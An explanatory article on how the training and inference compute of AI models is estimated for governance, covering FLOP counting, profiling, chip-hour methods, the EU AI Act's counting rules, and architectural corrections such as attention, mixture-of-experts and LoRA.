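# Compute profiling of AI models: estimating training and inference compute for governance

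## What compute is and what profiling a model means

Compute profiling means running an AI model on a small, known workload, recording the arithmetic operations and memory traffic it needs, and scaling the result up to something larger, such as a months-long training run or a chatbot with millions of users. "Compute" here means an amount of calculation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations it takes to train a model. Engineers profile models mostly to make them faster and cheaper. AI governance researchers use the same measurements, together with two other methods, to estimate how much compute was used to train a model or would be needed to run it.

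Governments need such figures because some laws impose duties based on training compute. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. Many developers do not publish their models' training compute, so the research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, has to estimate it for many of its entries. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes its methods.

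### Models, tokens and passes

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern, called the architecture. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one value inside the network influences another. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able".

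A model produces an output by making a forward pass. The tokens enter as lists of numbers, each layer of the network multiplies those numbers by its weights, and a prediction of the next token comes out. In training, a backward pass follows, in which the software compares the prediction with the correct answer and works back through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Training repeats this full pass, forward and backward, over all the training data, which for a modern language model runs to trillions of tokens. After training, the developer usually fixes the parameters and uses the model for inference, which requires only forward passes.

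### FLOP, FLOP/s and chips

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. (Floating-point numbers are a computer's version of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent.) Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Chips can do this in one step, but it counts as two FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* adopts this convention because chip makers use it to state chip speeds. It also warns that some profiling software counts the pair as one FLOP, which would halve the total.

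FLOP measures the total number of floating-point operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures the number performed per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarises an international scientific assessment. A single A100 would take about 10,000 years to perform that many operations.

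The A100 is an accelerator, a chip built to do many calculations at the same time. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are a more specialised kind. The A100's peak rate, the highest speed it can reach in theory, is 312 trillion operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so estimates from chip-hours have to correct for the difference.

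A chip has a different peak rate for each number format. FP32 stores a number in 32 bits, FP16 in 16 and FP8 in 8. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but it also saves memory and allows more operations per second. According to the blog post *mulling over matrix multiplications in cuda* (roopekj, 2025), Nvidia's tensor cores, the parts of its chips that specialise in multiplying matrices, have handled 16-bit numbers since 2017, and later generations added 8-bit and then 4-bit formats. Among the chips that Epoch AI found in research papers from 2021, the average peak rate was 6.5 x 10^13 FLOP/s at FP32 and 3.7 x 10^14 at FP16, which is between five and six times as high. An operation counts as one FLOP in either format, so the choice of format affects how many FLOP a chip could have performed in an hour but not how many a model needs. An outsider who estimates compute from chip hours without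 knowing the format can therefore be wrong by a factor of several.

### Why matrix multiplication dominates

A matrix is a table of numbers, and nearly all the arithmetic in a large neural network consists of multiplying one matrix by another. The cost follows from the definition. Take a matrix with m rows and k columns and multiply it by one with k rows and n columns. The result has m x n entries. To get each entry, the chip goes along a row of the first matrix and down a column of the second, multiplies the k pairs of numbers and adds up the products. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* counts this as k multiply-adds per entry, or 2k operations, which gives the rule:

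FLOP = 2 x m x k x n

Multiplying a 2-by-3 matrix by a 3-by-2 matrix takes 24 FLOP, because the result has four entries and each requires six operations. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a realistic size for a language model, takes 2 x 4,096 x 4,096 x 4,096, or about 1.4 x 10^11 FLOP. An A100 at its peak rate would finish this in under half a millisecond.

Inside a network, one of the two matrices usually holds weights and the other holds the data being processed. Let m be the number of tokens that the model processes together. The weight matrix then contains k x n parameters, and the rule comes to two FLOP per parameter per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that the backward pass takes twice as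 much compute. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two of the same size, one to find how the weights should change and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. The two passes together therefore take about three times the compute of the forward pass alone, or six FLOP per parameter per token. A widely used shortcut for estimating training compute is based on this figure.

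Operations other than matrix multiplication add little to the count. Rescaling values between layers, or applying a simple function to each one, takes only a handful of operations per value. A matrix multiplication uses each value n times, with one multiplication and one addition each time, so when n is 4,096 it takes more than 8,000 operations per value.

*Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured the imbalance in one layer of BERT, an early language model built on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models today. The paper grouped the layer's operations by type and compared the types by FLOP and by running time on Nvidia V100 chips.

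| Type of operation | Share of FLOP | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalisation | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Operations on single values | 0.03% | 13.5% |

An estimate that counted only the matrix multiplications in this layer would miss 0.2% of the FLOP but more than a third of the running time. The other operations take few FLOP but are slow because the chip spends most of their running time fetching numbers from memory and writing them back. The times in the table reflect the software and chips of 2020, and Ivanov and colleagues sped up the layer by 30% by moving less data. Better software leaves the FLOP counts largely unchanged because they depend on the layer's dimensions.

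This is also why a profile includes memory traffic. In FP16 each number takes two bytes, so the three 4,096-square matrices in the example above (two inputs and a result) take about 100 megabytes, and the chip performs about 1,365 operations for every byte it moves. According to NVIDIA's guide, a V100's speed is limited by memory below about 139 operations per byte and by arithmetic above that. Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers takes less than one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Larger matrices have a higher ratio, because doubling their sides multiplies the operations by eight and the data by only four. How To Scale Your Model gives this as a large part of why engineers favour architectures built from matrix multiplications.

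### Three routes to a figure

Operation counting estimates training compute without running the model. The estimator takes the dimensions of every layer from the architecture, applies the rule above to each, adds up the operations in one pass, and multiplies by the number of passes in training. This requires a description of the architecture and the amount of training data, including how many times the developer went through it.

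Profiling measures the compute used in a pass through a model instead of calculating it on paper. It requires a working copy of the model, a chip to run it on, and a profiler, which is software that records what a program does as it runs. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, used profiling to estimate how much computing power a fraud or disinformation campaign would take. Puri ran open text, image and audio models on a V100 and recorded each one with Nvidia's profiler, nvprof. To test nvprof, Puri also used it to count the FLOP in multiplications of square matrices of various sizes, and the counts agreed well with the formula. Puri notes that the compute for language models could have been derived from known equations. For image and audio models, measuring was simpler because the batch size (how many inputs the model handles at once), image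 dimensions and other settings complicate the derivation.

The chip-hour method estimates compute without using any information about the model. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak rate, and the fraction of that rate they achieved in practice. This fraction, called utilisation, is the least reliable factor because developers often don't report it and outsiders have to assume a value. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

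Access decides which of these methods a person can use.

| | Developer | Outsider with the weights | Outsider with public facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation counting | Yes | Cost of a pass; the training total only if the amount of data is public | Only if architecture and amount of data are public, or by guessing from similar models |
| Profiling | Yes | Cost of a pass | No |
| Chip-hours | Yes, from its own logs | Only if chips and hours are public | Only if chips and hours are public |

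Public information is sometimes enough to estimate a model's training compute. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) works out the training compute of eight small models as examples. For six of them, it calculates the number of operations from parameters and training tokens. For the other two, it uses the chip-hours listed in the model cards, the information sheets that developers release with their models.

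Much less information is available about closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on the footprint of language models in education research, suggests assuming that a closed model is about as large as an open one that performs equally well. On that basis, it gives order-of-magnitude estimates of 100 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for a given token) for the best models and 30 billion for the fast, cheap ones. Epoch AI bases its estimate of the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. It labels this estimate "speculative", meaning that it could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction.

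### The missing number of passes

An outsider who has the weights might seem to be in a strong position, with the finished model there to measure. For inference that is largely true. For training it is not, and the matrix rule shows why. The formula contains the dimensions of the matrices and nothing about the numbers inside them. A weight costs one multiplication and one addition per token whether it is still at its random starting value or has been through trillions of tokens of training. Profiling a trained model gives the cost of a pass, and the training total is

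training compute = FLOP per full pass x number of full passes

The weights do not show the second factor. It has to come from the developer, or from somebody's guess.

Models of similar size can differ widely in total training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data for multilingual models, lists the estimated training compute of a dozen open models, including four with about three billion parameters each. Profiling should show nearly the same compute per token for all four, but DatologyAI's model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, Meta's Llama 3.2 on 9 trillion, SmolLM3 on 11 trillion and a model in the Granite 4.0 series on 15 trillion. Their estimated totals therefore range from 1.8 x 10^22 to 2.7 x 10^23 FLOP, a fifteenfold difference.

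Ranking models by parameter count can put them in the wrong order for training compute. One of the European Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 x 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters, so it needs about a sixth as much compute per token, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its total is 1.3 x 10^23 FLOP, about 70% more than the larger model's.

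Similarly, a profile of a deployed service gives the compute used per request, but only the operator knows how many requests came in. For training, Epoch AI has a way to estimate compute without details of the data or the hardware. It fits a curve of benchmark scores against training compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question. This assumes that the model's developer got about as much performance out of each FLOP as the developers of the other models did. When Epoch AI used the method on leading language models from 2024, it therefore fitted the curve only to models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

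## Deciding which computation to count

Training compute is the amount of computation per pass multiplied by the number of passes, but an estimator must first decide which passes to count. Different choices can be correct for different purposes, and the resulting totals may be far apart. Developers run many passes that never update the final model's weights. They try out ideas on small models, abandon runs that go wrong, use other models to write training text, and train further models to grade answers. An estimate of a project's electricity use should include all of this work, because every pass used power. Someone using compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, as the EU's AI Act does, has reason to leave out work that did nothing for the finished model.

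### Compute outside pre-training

Training normally begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. It can include supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, where it writes its own answers and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people would prefer.

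Developers also train models on the output of other models. They may use synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model has generated, or distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, called the parent or teacher. In both cases, it is unclear how much of the compute spent on the other model should count toward the new model's total.

When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, so whether to count later training made little difference to the totals. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) roughly estimated the compute used to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3 405B. They assumed 9,000 steps of 16,000 examples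 each, averaging 1,000 tokens per example. At six FLOP per parameter per token, this gives 3.5 x 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the 3.8 x 10^25 that Meta used for pre-training.

Post-training can take a much larger share of training compute in models trained to reason step by step. DeepSeek used about 20% of the training compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that no other developer of reasoning models had published details of how it divided its compute. R1 came out in early 2025, so its 20% is weak evidence about later models.

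### The European Commission's two definitions

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains the EU's official counting rules. It gives "training compute" two meanings, so one model can have two official totals. The narrower meaning covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A provider uses it to check whether a model is general-purpose, for which the Commission's main indicator is 10^23 FLOP. The broader meaning, cumulative training compute, applies to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

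The AI Act only briefly explains what counts toward the cumulative total. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, refers to activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission considered a complete list impossible because training methods change quickly. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

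Under the Commission's rule, a provider that trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded samples. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. It can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

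When a developer builds a new model from existing weights, for example by averaging two models or starting training from an older one, the compute used to produce those weights also counts. In distillation, the compute used to train the teacher model does not count, even though the student learns from the teacher. The compute for the teacher's forward passes appears to fall under the rule on synthetic data if those passes produced private training data.

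Providers can also leave out the training of reward models and other auxiliary models, as well as purely diagnostic work such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They can also exclude compute that helped only because people learnt something from it, such as exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. This boundary is odd because a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten counts the compute for all 100, but a developer that keeps none because the experiment failed doesn't count any of it.

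The count also excludes activation recomputation. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two FLOP per parameter per token to the usual six, so the chips do a third more arithmetic for the same training. A hardware measurement would include this extra work, so the estimator would have to subtract it.

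Providers may use any estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to get, especially before training has finished. A provider that reports 10 units of compute may have used 13, so an acceptable estimate could omit almost a quarter of the true total, a larger share than DeepSeek used for all of R1's post-training.

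The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026. On 1 May 2026 the Commission's website still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. At the end of July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gave 10^23 FLOP as the current indicator for general-purpose models.

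The systemic-risk threshold is less settled. The Commission included a review of it among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. A new threshold would not by itself change what providers have to count.

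### A test based on parameter updates

Erben and colleagues tried to write a rule that would also work for training methods nobody has invented yet. They start by including all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model. For unclear cases they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs made specifically for this model, which depend on the model's state at that moment?

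The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question is meant to separate work specific to one training run from work that any developer could reuse, such as preparing a standard dataset.

Their clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, which learnt the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 x 10^13 FLOP per move, while training the network on the resulting move took only about 10^11 FLOP. The search did not change any weights, but it produced training examples that depended on how well the network played at that point and would have been much less useful to a different network. The search therefore counts under the second question, and leaving it out would make the total more than 500 times smaller.

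AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, so the AI Act's thresholds do not apply to it. But reinforcement learning for language models is similar, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. The more answers a developer generates for each one it trains on, the more compute an estimate based only on parameter updates leaves out.

Preference training for Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is less straightforward. The developers collected answers to a set of prompts, using both outside models and the model they were training. Another model graded the answers, and the developers paired better answers with worse ones. A frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, then calculated the probability that it would write each answer. The developers trained the model to favour the better answers, using the reference model's probabilities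 for comparison.

Erben and colleagues exclude the answers and the grades because other developers could use them to train other models. They include the reference model's calculations, which are useful only for this model, and the training itself. Training takes six FLOP per parameter per token and the reference model's forward pass takes two, which gives

8 x 405 billion parameters x 150 million tokens = about 5 x 10^20 FLOP

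Training the original model took about 4 x 10^25, roughly 80,000 times as much.

The case also shows a weakness in the test. Some of the answers came from the model itself and so depended on its state, as AlphaGo Zero's moves did, but Erben and colleagues leave these answers out because they are reusable. Reusability is a matter of degree, so two careful estimators could answer the second question differently for the same data.

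To limit paperwork, the study proposes that developers need not track small items in detail if they together make up less than 20% of training compute. This threshold is based on the error in the compute estimates, because tracking smaller amounts would add detail that the estimates are too imprecise to support. Across 23 estimates, operation counts and chip-hour estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) reduces the difference to a factor of about 1.18, or 18%, which the study rounds up to 20%.

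Small amounts of compute can noticeably affect a model. Tülu's average score across a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2 after preference training. Erben and colleagues also cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% of its original compute. They would therefore let the regulator ask for any item, however small, if it seemed relevant to risk. This safeguard is sensible, but it works only if the regulator knows the item exists.

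### Where the study and the guidelines disagree

The largest disagreement is over synthetic data. Under the study's test, generating reusable synthetic data does not count, whether or not the developer publishes it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the Act's recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include, but they object to counting it, mostly on practical grounds. A developer might keep one answer in ten or one in a hundred, so there is no standard amount of compute per sample. The data may also come from many sources. The developers of UltraFeedback, a collection of graded answers, used 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute is not public. Erben and colleagues also want to treat a company that generates its own data the same way as one that buys it.

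The European Commission deals with the first objection by counting every sample, including rejected ones. A developer with good logs can do this, but it is harder for one that buys private data, because the rule makes no exception for purchases and the buyer may not know how many samples the supplier threw away. Publishing a dataset can also lower a model's official compute under this rule without changing the model. The study's rule, however, would leave out compute that improves the model, possibly in very large amounts, and it fits the recital less well.

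The two also treat combined models differently. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and uses their weights to build a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The Commission's rule on existing weights points to a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten and report 10^25 FLOP, arguing that combining models mostly pools abilities they already have. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. They found no evidence of anyone doing so and would revisit the rule if it happened.

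Their approach to merging is closer to the Commission's. They count the compute for a base shared by several specialised models once, then add the compute for each specialisation.

### Number formats and the BitNet adjustment

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. Industry uses the same convention. The *Issue Brief* of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends counting each numerical operation once at any precision, including integer arithmetic (calculations with whole numbers). The Forum argues that the number of operations matters most for capabilities. Erben and colleagues agree that, for the same number of FLOP, a model trained in FP32 performs only slightly better than one trained in FP16.

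Erben and colleagues make an exception for BitNet, a type of model whose weights take up one bit each. Multiplying by such a weight either keeps or reverses a number's sign, so a chip can replace multiplications with additions and subtractions. In published figures for a 30-billion-parameter model, ordinary 16-bit arithmetic used about 38 times as much energy as BitNet's, so Erben and colleagues divide the usual six FLOP per parameter per token by 38 to get 0.16.

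This mistakenly converts a saving in energy into a saving in operations. An addition that uses less energy still counts as one operation. If every multiplication disappeared from both the forward and the backward pass, the count would fall from six operations per weight to three. A count of 0.16 would mean about one operation for every six weights, but each weight needs at least one.

The result also depends on which energy figures one chooses. Published savings range from 8.8 to 38.8 times, which would put the coefficient between 0.68 and 0.15. The study describes its adjusted formula as an estimate for inference as well, but the original coefficient of six includes the backward pass, and the coefficient for inference is only two. If energy were the right basis, the same reasoning would give an FP16 model fewer FLOP than an FP32 model, which contradicts the study's own rule.

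Because of this error, a BitNet model with 10^26 FLOP by the usual formula would be counted at 2.7 x 10^24, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The same passage of the study recommends counting the operations that the chip actually performs, which is a better method than applying the coefficient.

### The developers' own rules

The Frontier Model Forum agrees with the Commission that recomputation and discarded versions of a model should not count. It also treats separately trained models as a single model if a developer joins them and then trains them further together, so all their compute counts toward one total. A chatbot and its separately trained safety filter still count as two models, each with its own total.

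The brief accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring the operations that rescale values between layers. It also proposes that a developer with several versions of one base model above a threshold should report only the best one every six months. This would save much repeated work, but regulators would see only one total even though the versions may have had quite different post-training.

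The brief has no rule for counting the compute used for synthetic data, distillation or reward models, so two developers could follow it and still report very different totals for similar models.

| Item | European Commission, cumulative total | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | In, including rejected samples | Out if reusable | No rule |
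| Training a distillation parent | Out | Out | No rule |
| Training a reward model | Out | Out, unless the two models train each other | No rule |
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Out | Out | Discarded branches out |
| Building a model from existing weights | Their training compute is in | Largest model only for a mixture of experts | In if the parts train together |
| Tolerance | 30% error in the total | Under 20% need not be tracked in detail | Under 5% for approximations |

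### One model under two sets of rules

A made-up example shows how much the choice can matter. A developer pre-trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens. It then uses an existing 400-billion-parameter model to generate 2 trillion tokens of synthetic text, keeps the best 500 billion and fine-tunes the new model on them. The synthetic text stays private. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates 1 trillion tokens of answers, a simple program checks them, and the developer trains the model on all of them. Generating a token takes two FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes six.

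| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 x 100 billion x 14 trillion | 8.4 x 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic text | 2 x 400 billion x 2 trillion | 1.6 x 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on the text it kept | 6 x 100 billion x 500 billion | 0.3 x 10^24 |
| Writing answers in reinforcement learning | 2 x 100 billion x 1 trillion | 0.2 x 10^24 |
| Training on those answers | 6 x 100 billion x 1 trillion | 0.6 x 10^24 |

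Under the Commission's cumulative definition, every row counts and the total is 1.11 x 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk. Under the test from Erben and colleagues, the answers generated during reinforcement learning count because they depend on the model's current state, but the synthetic text does not count because another developer could use it. The total is then 9.5 x 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together make up about 12% of this total, so the developer would not have to track them in detail.

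Whether rejected samples count is enough to decide the matter here. If the Commission counted only the 500 billion tokens that the developer kept, generation would add 0.4 x 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.6 x 10^24, and the total would be 9.9 x 10^24. Publishing the synthetic text would lower the Commission's total to 9.5 x 10^24, the same as the study's.

The Commission's total is 17% higher than the study's, within the 30% error that the Commission tolerates. With heavier use of synthetic data, the gap soon exceeds 30%. If the developer generated 20 trillion tokens and still kept only 500 billion, the Commission's total would rise to 2.55 x 10^25 FLOP, while the study's would stay at 9.5 x 10^24.

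## Counting operations from a model's architecture

Once an estimator has decided which passes to count, the cheapest way to a figure is arithmetic on the model's description. For a language model the calculation often fits on one line:

training compute = 6 x parameters x tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), a study of how language models improve with size, data and compute, used the rule in this form, and it has since become common practice. The rule is off by a few percent for a large model trained on fairly short texts, but for some designs the plain parameter count gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

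### Where the six comes from

Each weight takes two FLOP per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, because the backward pass needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass. Both use the gradient of the layer's outputs, which is how much the error would change if each output changed slightly. The first multiplies this gradient by the weights to get the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the software passes back to the previous layer. The second multiplies it by the inputs to get the gradient of the weights.

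*How To Scale Your Model* derives the count from the sizes of the three matrix products. X holds m tokens with k numbers each, W is a weight matrix with k rows and n columns, and Y is the output. A "d" marks a gradient, and a "T" means the rows and columns are swapped.

| Step | Product | Sizes | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Y = X W | (m x k) by (k x n) | 2mkn |
| Gradient of the inputs | dX = dY W^T | (m x n) by (n x k) | 2mkn |
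| Gradient of the weights | dW = X^T dY | (k x m) by (m x n) | 2mkn |

The total is 6mkn. Since W has k x n parameters and the layer processes m tokens, this is six FLOP per parameter per token.

Updating the weights takes some further arithmetic, but only once per batch. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on batches of 16 million tokens, so the update added a negligible number of operations per token. With very small batches the update does matter, and Epoch AI then estimates that the backward pass takes three times as many operations as the forward pass, instead of twice as many. The first layer's backward pass takes only about as many operations as its forward pass, because it has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, usually saves no operations, because the software still multiplies the switched-off values by zero,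 according to Epoch AI.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule's largest omission is in attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on other tokens. For every token, the model calculates a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token it can draw on to get scores, then averages those tokens' values, weighted by the scores. The rule covers calculating the queries, keys and values, because the matrices that produce them consist of parameters. It omits the scoring and averaging, which multiply calculated numbers by each other rather than by parameters. This omitted work grows with the context length, the number of tokens the model handles as one text.

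Let d be the model's width, the number of values that represent a token inside the network, and n the context length. Scoring one pair of tokens takes about 2d FLOP and averaging takes another 2d. A language model may look only at earlier tokens, so on average each token has about n/2 others to compare itself with. The forward pass therefore needs 2nd extra FLOP per token in each layer, and training needs three times as much:

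extra training FLOP per token = 6 x layers x context length x width

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) uses this figure of 6nd per layer. *How To Scale Your Model* uses 12nd, twice as much, because it counts every pair of tokens, including pairs with later tokens that the model cannot use. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) distinguishes models like GPT-2, which use only earlier tokens and so need half the pairs, from models like BERT, which use tokens in both directions and need all the pairs.

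In the models Kaplan and colleagues studied, a layer of width d has about 12d^2 parameters, which take 72d^2 FLOP per token in training. Comparing tokens in attention adds 6nd FLOP, where n is the context length, which increases the total by n/(12d). Kaplan and colleagues left this out because it is only about 5% at their usual context of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600. At a context of 100,000 tokens, the same model would use about five times as much compute to compare tokens as for its parameters.

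The vocabulary parameters also need separate treatment. A language model starts by looking up each token in an embedding table, which has one row for every vocabulary entry. A lookup requires no arithmetic, so Epoch AI counts it as zero FLOP. The output layer scores every possible next token by multiplying by a matrix of the same size, which takes the full six FLOP per parameter. Some models use one matrix for both steps. The total parameter count then gives the right answer, because it includes the matrix once and the model multiplies by it once. If the matrices are separate, the total also includes the embedding table, which is used only for lookups.

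Kaplan and colleagues excluded both from their parameter count and called the result "non-embedding" compute. This hardly changes the total for a large model. But one of their smallest models had two layers with a width of 128, which held only about 393,000 parameters, while its output layer, with a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, held 6.4 million. Counting only the layers' parameters gives 2.4 million FLOP per token in training. Including attention and the output layer gives 43 million, 18 times as much. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* finds that leaving out the output layer causes a large, systematic error for smaller models, which matters to researchers who train small models to predict how large ones will behave.

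The rule is much more accurate if the parameter count includes the vocabulary. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared it with a full count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's result, even though it treated the embedding lookup as a matrix multiplication, which adds operations that a chip need not perform. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also deals with small models but keeps the attention term, because that term is too large to ignore at that size.

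### Llama 3.1 405B by the rule and in detail

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to do both calculations. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 x 405 billion x 15.6 trillion = 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP

which is also the figure that Meta reports. Erben and colleagues compared this with a detailed count and got 4.06 x 10^25, about 7% more. They do not print the intermediate steps, but Meta's paper contains the dimensions needed to reconstruct them: 126 layers, a width of 16,384, a vocabulary of 128,000, and feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) with an inner width of 53,248.

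| Part | Parameters | Training FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | 71.9 billion | 4.3 x 10^11 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 329.8 billion | 19.8 x 10^11 |
| Embedding table | 2.1 billion | 0 |
| Output layer | 2.1 billion | 0.1 x 10^11 |
| Comparing tokens, 8,192-token context | none | 1.0 x 10^11 |
| Comparing tokens, 131,072-token context | none | 16.2 x 10^11 |

The parameters add up to 405.8 billion, which is consistent with the model's name. Meta used the shorter context for most of training and the longer one for roughly 5%. Weighting the last two rows accordingly and multiplying by 15.6 trillion tokens gives 4.06 x 10^25 FLOP, the same as the detailed figure from Erben and colleagues.

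Nearly all of the gap between the two totals comes from comparing tokens. The long texts account for almost half of the gap, although they make up only a twentieth of the data. If Meta had used the long context throughout, the total would have been 6.3 x 10^25 operations, about two-thirds more than the simple rule gives. Erben and colleagues recommend the simple rule for most models and a more detailed formula if developers begin to train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

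Even the detailed count assumes that the chips skip comparisons with later tokens. If they made those comparisons and then discarded the results, the total would be 4.3 x 10^25. Meta also packed several documents into one sequence and stopped the model from comparing tokens across them, so training needed somewhat fewer comparisons than the table indicates.

### Models that use their parameters differently

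The rule assumes that every parameter is used in one multiply-add per token in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. This assumption is false for several common designs, and each requires its own correction.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends every token to a few of them. Each expert is trained on only some of the tokens, so the rule should use the number of active parameters. *NITP* (2026), a paper on a new training objective, counts the attention matrices and the output layer in full, then adds the parameters of one expert multiplied by the number of experts that a token passes through. It multiplies the sum by six.

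Using a model's total parameter count instead of the number active for each token can seriously overestimate its compute. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 38 billion for each token, and it estimates the model's training compute at 2.9 x 10^24 FLOP. This is well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but using all 671 billion parameters would give around 5 x 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold.

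Erben and colleagues likewise count only the non-zero weights in a finer kind of sparsity, in which developers set half of the weights in each small block to zero so that Nvidia's chips can skip them.

Fine-tuning often freezes most of a model's weights, so they no longer change. The most popular method, LoRA, adds a pair of narrow matrices beside each large one and trains only those. The frozen weights still take part in the forward pass, and the backward pass still goes through them to reach trainable matrices in earlier layers. As *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) explains, freezing a weight removes only the calculation of its own gradient. That leaves four FLOP per parameter per token instead of six. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, likewise treats LoRA's backward pass as using as much compute as its forward pass. Hugging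 Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA at about 67%, or four-sixths, of the compute of ordinary fine-tuning.

The matrices that LoRA adds are small enough to neglect. A pair with an inner width of 16 has 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix it modifies. Training the pair at six FLOP per weight per token raises the coefficient from 4 to 4.05.

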